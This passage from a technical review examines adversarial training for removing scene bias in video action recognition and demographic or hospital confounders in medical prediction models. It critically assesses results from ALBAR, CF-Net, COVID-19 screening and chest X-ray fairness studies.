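| Entropy | 71.6 | 46.0 | 3.0 | 44.3 |
| Reversed loss and entropy | 72.2 | 46.8 | 0.5 | 46.7 |
| All three | 72.8 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 53.2 |

The second row shows a weakness of contrasted accuracy. The reversed loss made the network slightly worse at recognising people on new backgrounds, yet its contrasted accuracy rose by more than 14 points because it misclassified every frozen clip. This does not prove that the network had no information about the right answer, since random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

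This also affects how to read ALBAR's main result, an increase in contrasted accuracy from 27.8% to 53.2%. About 9.6 points of the gain come from recognising more actions on new backgrounds, and the other 15.8 come from no longer recognising their frozen versions, which the training directly rewards. ALBAR's contrasted accuracy is 13 points higher than StillMix's, but its accuracy on new backgrounds is only 1.7 points higher, which is about the size of the variation between StillMix's three runs.

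Fioresi and colleagues also found that the altered UCF-101 videos still showed some of the original background, such as snow around a skier, because Li and colleagues had cut out each person with a rectangular box. Fioresi and colleagues replaced the boxes with close outlines. Without debiasing, accuracy was 42.3% on the old version and 18.8% on the new one. On the new version, StillMix reached 24.7% and ALBAR 26.3%. The close outlines may also remove useful objects, which would make the new test harder for reasons unrelated to background bias.

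On the real videos in ARAS, the improvement was smaller, from 57.6% to 59.8%. The method is sensitive to the weight of the reversed loss. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy on the original HMDB-51 videos from 73.2% to 67.8%, and raising it to 4 lowered it to 51.5%. On new backgrounds, accuracy fell more, from 53.2% to 27.8%.

The same approach can work outside video if every input has a copy that lacks the essential information. Fioresi and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, using the background without the bird as the copy. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 50.0% to 59.5%, though they describe this as a quick experiment.

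### When the scene is legitimate evidence

ALBAR assumes that no static information should be useful, which Fioresi and colleagues list as a limitation. People can recognise fencing in a photograph, and few would call that a mistake. Location is also good evidence when the movement is unclear.

Suppose the movements in a video make playing the violin 20 times as likely as playing baseball, but the baseball field in the background makes baseball 200 times as likely as the violin. Together, these give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of baseball. If these ratios hold for the videos the system will process, baseball is the better answer, and a network that ignored the field would be wrong more often. The field becomes a harmful shortcut if the system has to work on different videos, such as recordings of concerts in stadiums.

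Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, measured how much accuracy depends on the scene background. They trained networks on 50 actions from Kinetics, then tested them on ordinary videos and on videos that placed a person performing one action on the background of another. The last column covers the cases where the network named the background's action.

| Training | Ordinary videos (%) | Swapped: person's action (%) | Swapped: background's action (%) |
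|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 |
| Person only | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Both, with learned weighting | 52.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
| Whole frame, with swapped videos added | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

Removing the background made the network almost equally accurate on both kinds of video, as invariant features should, but more than halved its accuracy on ordinary videos. Some of that loss may come from objects that were removed with the background. Giving the network both the whole frame and the cut-out person improved every measure slightly. Adding swapped videos to the training data reduced the bias more, but lowered accuracy on ordinary videos by 3.4 points.

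Some actions can hardly take place in a different scene. Duan and colleagues could not find unusual locations for "jumping into pool" or "snowmobiling", and some category names, such as "biking through snow", include the scene. Adversarial training that removed all information about snow would make biking through snow look like any other biking. Removing scene information makes more sense for actions such as singing, which people can do almost anywhere.

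Whether a model should ignore the background also depends on its intended use. A fixed security camera records nearly the same background all day, so the background is of little use for identifying what people are doing at a particular moment. In a related task, detecting unusual events in surveillance videos, features from ALBAR raised the AUROC from 82.4% to 84.9%. By contrast, there would be little reason to make a search engine for sports videos ignore the playing field.

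### Scene bias in video-language models

Video-language models, which answer questions about videos in words, are also biased by the background. Zhou and colleagues gave several of these models videos with swapped backgrounds and five possible answers, including the person's action and the action that matched the background. InternVL3-8B chose the person's action in 40.3% of cases and the background's in 48.8%. A much larger version, with 78 billion parameters, chose the person's action more often (45.7%) but the background's almost as often (48.4%). Giving the model more frames increased correct answers and reduced errors caused by the background.

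An instruction can also reduce the bias without any training. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to consider only the person, it chose the action suggested by the background 4.75 points less often. They then had another model repeatedly rewrite the instruction based on its scores, and the best version reduced these errors by 9.85 points. A user can drop the instruction when the scene is useful, but can't restore scene information that an adversary has removed from a model's features. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

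*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model wrongly infers an action from the scene or a scene from the action. A model may report skiing when shown an empty snowy mountain, or a boxing ring when two people are boxing in a library. The test has 719 videos of actions in unusual places and 601 of scenes without people. The model gets credit for a fact only if it answers "yes" to a true description and "no" to a plausible false one, so random guessing earns 25%.

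Their own model keeps scene information. It divides the video into tokens that summarise the layout of the frames and tokens that summarise changes over time, and prevents the two kinds from exchanging information directly inside the language model. The words of the question and answer can draw on both. The model averaged 57.9%, compared with 41.3% for VideoChat2, the best earlier model in the comparison. The improvement came from recognising unusual scenes (80.3% against 51.0%) and not reporting actions in empty ones (54.9% against 30.8%). It scored lower than VideoChat2 (38.4% against 42.0%) at recognising actions in unusual places, the task closest to Choi and colleagues' original concern.

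Work from 2026 continues to find and address these shortcuts, mostly through training data and model design. *InstrAct* (2026) separates the features of the action from the background in instructional videos, where a model can guess the action from the objects on display. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) showed the same actions in computer-generated videos of an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium. Accuracy for some actions, including golf, varied significantly with the background. The study therefore had to keep the background fixed when testing for other biases, because a difference between scenes could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between groups of people.

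*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) trains a video-language model on altered clips whose correct answer depends on motion. One method plays a video of someone opening a door backwards and changes the answer to "closing". If the model gets each clip equally often in both directions, every frame appears equally often with each answer. The door, the room and the person's clothes then give no clue to the answer, which removes the scene shortcut without an adversary or scene labels. This works only for actions with an inverse, such as opening and closing or putting something down and picking it up. Other questions use a moving window over still footage, or are about when an action occurs in three joined clips.

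## Hospital, age and ethnicity in medical prediction

Medical researchers can rarely find patients and healthy volunteers who differ only in the disease. In one collection of brain scans, the average age was 51 for people with HIV and 45 for healthy controls. Brains change with age, so a network trained on these scans can do fairly well by detecting age and labelling the older brains as infected. Age is a *confounder*, a variable that affects the input and is also related to the diagnosis, and so creates a misleading association between the two.

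A traditional remedy is to match each patient with a control of the same age, but this means discarding everyone without a match. Another is to estimate the effect of age on each measurement and subtract it before training. This doesn't suit a network that learns its own features from the scan, because those features don't exist before training. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) used an adversary instead.

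### An adversary trained on healthy controls

Their network, CF-Net, has a feature extractor that turns a three-dimensional scan into 4,096 numbers, a label predictor for the diagnosis, and an adversary that predicts the person's age. It differs from a DANN in the adversary's loss and in which people's data the adversary is trained on.

Age is a continuous variable, and dividing it into bands would hide differences within each band. The adversary therefore outputs a number, and its loss is

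L = −corr²(true age, predicted age)

where corr is the correlation over a batch of people. The adversary makes the squared correlation as large as it can, and the feature extractor makes it small. An invented example with three people aged 30, 50 and 70 shows the advantage over the more common mean squared error:

| Adversary's predictions | Mean squared error | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
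| 30, 50, 70 | 0 | 1 |
| 130, 150, 170 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 1,067 | 1 |
| 50, 65, 50 | 342 | 0 |

Squared error would give the feature extractor the highest reward for the second row, although those predictions reveal everyone's age exactly. Squared correlation rewards it only for the last row, which solves the problem of the confidently wrong adversary for continuous attributes. If even the best possible adversary had a correlation of 0, the average age would be the same for every value of the features, but the features could still reveal whether someone was close to the average age or far from it.

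The adversary trains only on the healthy controls. The patients are older, and HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain, so across the whole group a feature that detects HIV helps to predict age. An adversary trained on everyone would penalise that feature. None of the controls has HIV, so the adversary can learn only the signs of normal ageing. This enforces independence given the label, but for one label only, much as Beutel and colleagues did by training an adversary on low earners. The features may still reveal age among the patients, and if HIV changes part of the brain in the same way as normal ageing does, the network loses that evidence of HIV.

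The test used scans of 223 controls and 122 patients. Each person's result came from a network that had not trained on their scan. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients detected and the share of controls correctly classified as controls. All figures are percentages.

| | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| Balanced accuracy, 122 patients and 122 controls of similar age | 68.4 | 74.2 |
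| Younger patients detected | 36.3 | 62.7 |
| Older patients detected | 65.7 | 76.4 |

The ordinary network missed almost two thirds of the younger patients, as one would expect if it relied on age. Zhao and colleagues also trained a new probe to predict the controls' ages from each trained network's features. Its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for CF-Net, which was not significantly different from 0. Maps of the most important pixels showed that the ordinary network relied on areas near the ventricles and cerebellum, which are known markers of ageing, while CF-Net relied more on areas that other research has linked to HIV.

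CF-Net detected more patients partly because it labelled more people as infected. The published figures imply that it correctly cleared about 73% of controls, compared with 83% for the ordinary network. The size of its overall advantage is unclear because the paper gives the ordinary network's detection rate as 59.8% in the full group but 52.5% in the age-matched group. These figures should be the same, since both groups contain the same 122 patients and nobody retrained the networks. CF-Net's advantage in balanced accuracy is about 2 points in both groups if 59.8% is right, and about 6 points in both if 52.5% is right.

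Some tasks have no obvious control group. When Zhao and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents, the confounder was puberty, which was further advanced in the girls. They trained CF-Net's adversary on boys only, on girls only and on everyone. On a subset matched for pubertal stage, the ordinary network was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for CF-Net with the adversary trained on boys, 84.3% with girls and 83.3% with everyone. They attribute this to the boys covering the whole range of pubertal stages, whereas few girls were at an early stage. They also warn that if two groups don't overlap at all on a confounder, no method can be guaranteed to remove the bias using the data alone.

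### COVID-19 screening in four hospital groups

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) tried to make a COVID-19 screening test work equally well for different ethnic groups and hospitals. Their network uses routine blood tests and vital signs, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, to predict whether a patient arriving at an emergency department has the disease. The adversary receives the predicted probability and the true diagnosis, as in Zhang and colleagues' method for equalised odds.

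They added a term to the usual loss. With L_P for the predictor's loss, L_A for the adversary's and α for the adversarial weight, the predictor minimises

L = L_P + L_P/L_A − α·L_A

The extra term also pushes the predictor to increase L_A. Its derivative with respect to L_A raises the effective adversarial weight from α to α + L_P/L_A². If L_P is 0.3, the addition is 30 when L_A is 0.1, but only 0.3 when L_A is 1. The adversary therefore has the most influence when it is nearly perfect, which is when the gradient from ordinary gradient reversal almost vanishes.

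For the ethnicity test, the team trained the network on Oxford hospital records of 114,957 pre-pandemic visits and 701 first-wave patients with COVID-19. They tested it on 72,223 patients from Oxford's second wave and from three other hospital groups. They measured unfairness by the standard deviations of the true positive rate and the false positive rate across ethnic groups. Equalised odds requires both standard deviations to be 0. The table shows them in percentage points, without and then with the adversary.

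| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with COVID-19 | 2,012 | 2,005 | 439 | 144 |
| Spread of true positive rates | 3.87 → 2.24 | 4.90 → 4.80 | 9.85 → 9.75 | 9.64 → 9.54 |
| Spread of false positive rates | 5.74 → 5.39 | 3.61 → 3.61 | 5.10 → 3.87 | 10.39 → 9.70 |

The adversary reduced performance very little. AUROC changed by at most 0.01 at any hospital group, and sensitivity (the true positive rate) by about 2 percentage points. Both networks used a threshold chosen to detect 90% of cases but detected only 84% to 87% in the test data, so the shortfall came mainly from applying the threshold to new patients.

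The benefit was also small, especially outside Oxford, where the spread of true positive rates fell by 0.1 points at each hospital group. In Bedfordshire, one patient could account for a difference of that size. Yang, Soltan and colleagues describe equalised odds as "demonstrably improved", which is fair for Oxford but overstates the change at the other three groups. They suggest that balanced training data would help, since more than 80% of the pre-pandemic Oxford patients were white.

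The test of hospital bias pooled records from all four hospital groups, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. With the adversary, the spread of true positive rates across hospital groups fell from 2.00 to 1.73 points, and the spread of false positive rates fell from 5.29 to 4.80. Sensitivity stayed at about 88%. Giving the adversary the true diagnosis was important because COVID-19 accounted for 12% of the Bedfordshire records but 2% of the Oxford records, most of which predate the pandemic. Every hospital group in the test was also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps at a new hospital.

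### Age and sex as medical evidence

Ethnicity should clearly play no part in some decisions, but Yang, Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether medical predictions should exclude such attributes. Age is a risk factor for diabetes, and sex is one for breast cancer. Without these factors, a model would make worse predictions, which would harm patients.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, that invariant features may require a model to treat people differently according to their group. Suppose a sign of disease is visible on the X-rays of 30 in 100 older patients and 10 in 100 younger ones. A feature that records the sign reveals something about age. To make the feature equally common in both groups, at 20 in 100, the network must ignore the sign in 10 of the older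 patients and report it in 10 younger patients who don't have it, which it can do only by detecting age.

Fairness measures can also improve because a model gets worse for the group it served best. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this *levelling down*. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses would narrow the gap between two groups. If a model is right for 90% of adults and 80% of children, replacing half of its predictions this way lowers the figures to 70% and 65%, which halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off. Doctors would want better accuracy for the children, but an adversary's loss doesn't distinguish between the two ways of closing the gap.

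Neither objection rules out removing *some* demographic information. Parikh and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using normalizing flows to hide the patient's sex. They had removed half of the women with the disease from the data to make the base rates differ. For edema (fluid in the lungs), a probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.98 to about 0.6, while the AUROC for the disease fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. The ordinary network evidently encoded sex much more strongly than predicting edema required. The equalised odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05 with features made invariant overall, and to 0.02 with features made invariant within each class. But the gap between men and women in the reliability of positive predictions rose from 0.08 to 0.16 with overall invariance and to 0.13 with within-class invariance.

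### Fairness at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether such gains carry over to other hospitals, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five collections from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. The methods included ordinary training, a DANN, a DANN that takes the diagnosis into account, and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

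The main measure was the gap between groups in the rate of missed disease, which reached 30 percentage points for age in ordinary networks. The gap tended to be larger in networks whose features contained more information about the attribute. For age, this correlation was 0.82 when the task was to recognise healthy X-rays. On new patients from Boston, both the DANN and GroupDRO could close the gap with little loss of AUROC.

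A small gap in Boston did not guarantee a small gap elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap on data from elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to −0.50, and it was negative in five cases. In a separate example, an ordinary network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at nearly the same rate at Stanford. In Boston, this error was 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men than at Stanford, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

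A hospital buying a model therefore needs another way to choose one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that used only the Boston data, across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Choosing the networks whose features contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside collections than choosing those with the smallest gap on the Boston data. When they picked the network with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, the DANN had the smallest average gap on the outside collections.

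This is the best evidence for adversarial training in medicine, though it is less certain than the published p-values suggest. The comparison between the DANN and ordinary training has a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷, but the rank test used cannot produce a p-value that small from two sets of 42 results. The test was apparently run on 1,000 random resamples of those results. If so, drawing more resamples would make the p-value smaller without adding evidence.

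The result is consistent with the objections to complete invariance, because the selection excluded networks whose AUROC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary network. That rule favours partial removal. The fairer networks also had drawbacks that AUROC did not measure. When the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration (how well predicted probabilities match true frequencies). The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age.

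### Simpler methods in 2025 and 2026

The DANN has done less well in later comparisons. In *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025), Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues combined ten collections of mammograms from different countries and treated each as a domain. They trained small classifiers on frozen features from MammoCLIP, a network pre-trained on mammograms. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the F1 score across the collections.

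| Training | Diagnosis | Breast density |
|---|---|---|
| One collection, tested on the others | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| All collections pooled | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.17 |
| DANN | 0.54 ± 0.14 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| GroupDRO | 0.57 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.08 |

Pooling the data made by far the largest difference. Compared with plain pooling, the DANN made errors on breast density more even across the density classes, but lowered the F1 score for both density and diagnosis. GroupDRO made the errors about as even and raised the F1 score for density, but it also did worse on diagnosis.

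Differences in base rates between the collections probably explain much of the DANN's poor result on diagnosis. The Lebanese collection has 1,993 benign scans and 2 malignant ones, while the Iraqi collection has 125 malignant scans and no benign ones. Diagnosis is therefore a good predictor of country, just as it was a good predictor of age in the HIV study. Training the adversary on scans with the same diagnosis, as CF-Net does, would avoid this problem, but Germani and colleagues did not try it. The last three rows used training data from all ten collections, so they don't test performance at a new hospital.

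Removing demographic information can also help without an adversary. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the frozen features of chest X-ray networks. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often ill patients were declared healthy, even though nonlinear probes could still recover some demographic information. An attacker could still tell just as easily whether a patient's X-rays had been in the training data. That privacy risk depended mostly on the size of the classifier and how long it was trained.

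*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) gives a more favourable result for adversaries. It reports removing sex and age from the features of chest CT scans while preserving predictions of lung cancer risk, but it did not test the method on race or location.

Small groups make such results hard to judge. Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, used gradient reversal to hide age in a dataset of 768 women. In their main test, the number of diabetic women over 50 whom the model detected rose from five of nine (56%) to seven of nine (78%). When the team repeated the experiment with five other random splits of the data, the gap between age groups narrowed in three, widened in one and stayed the same in one.
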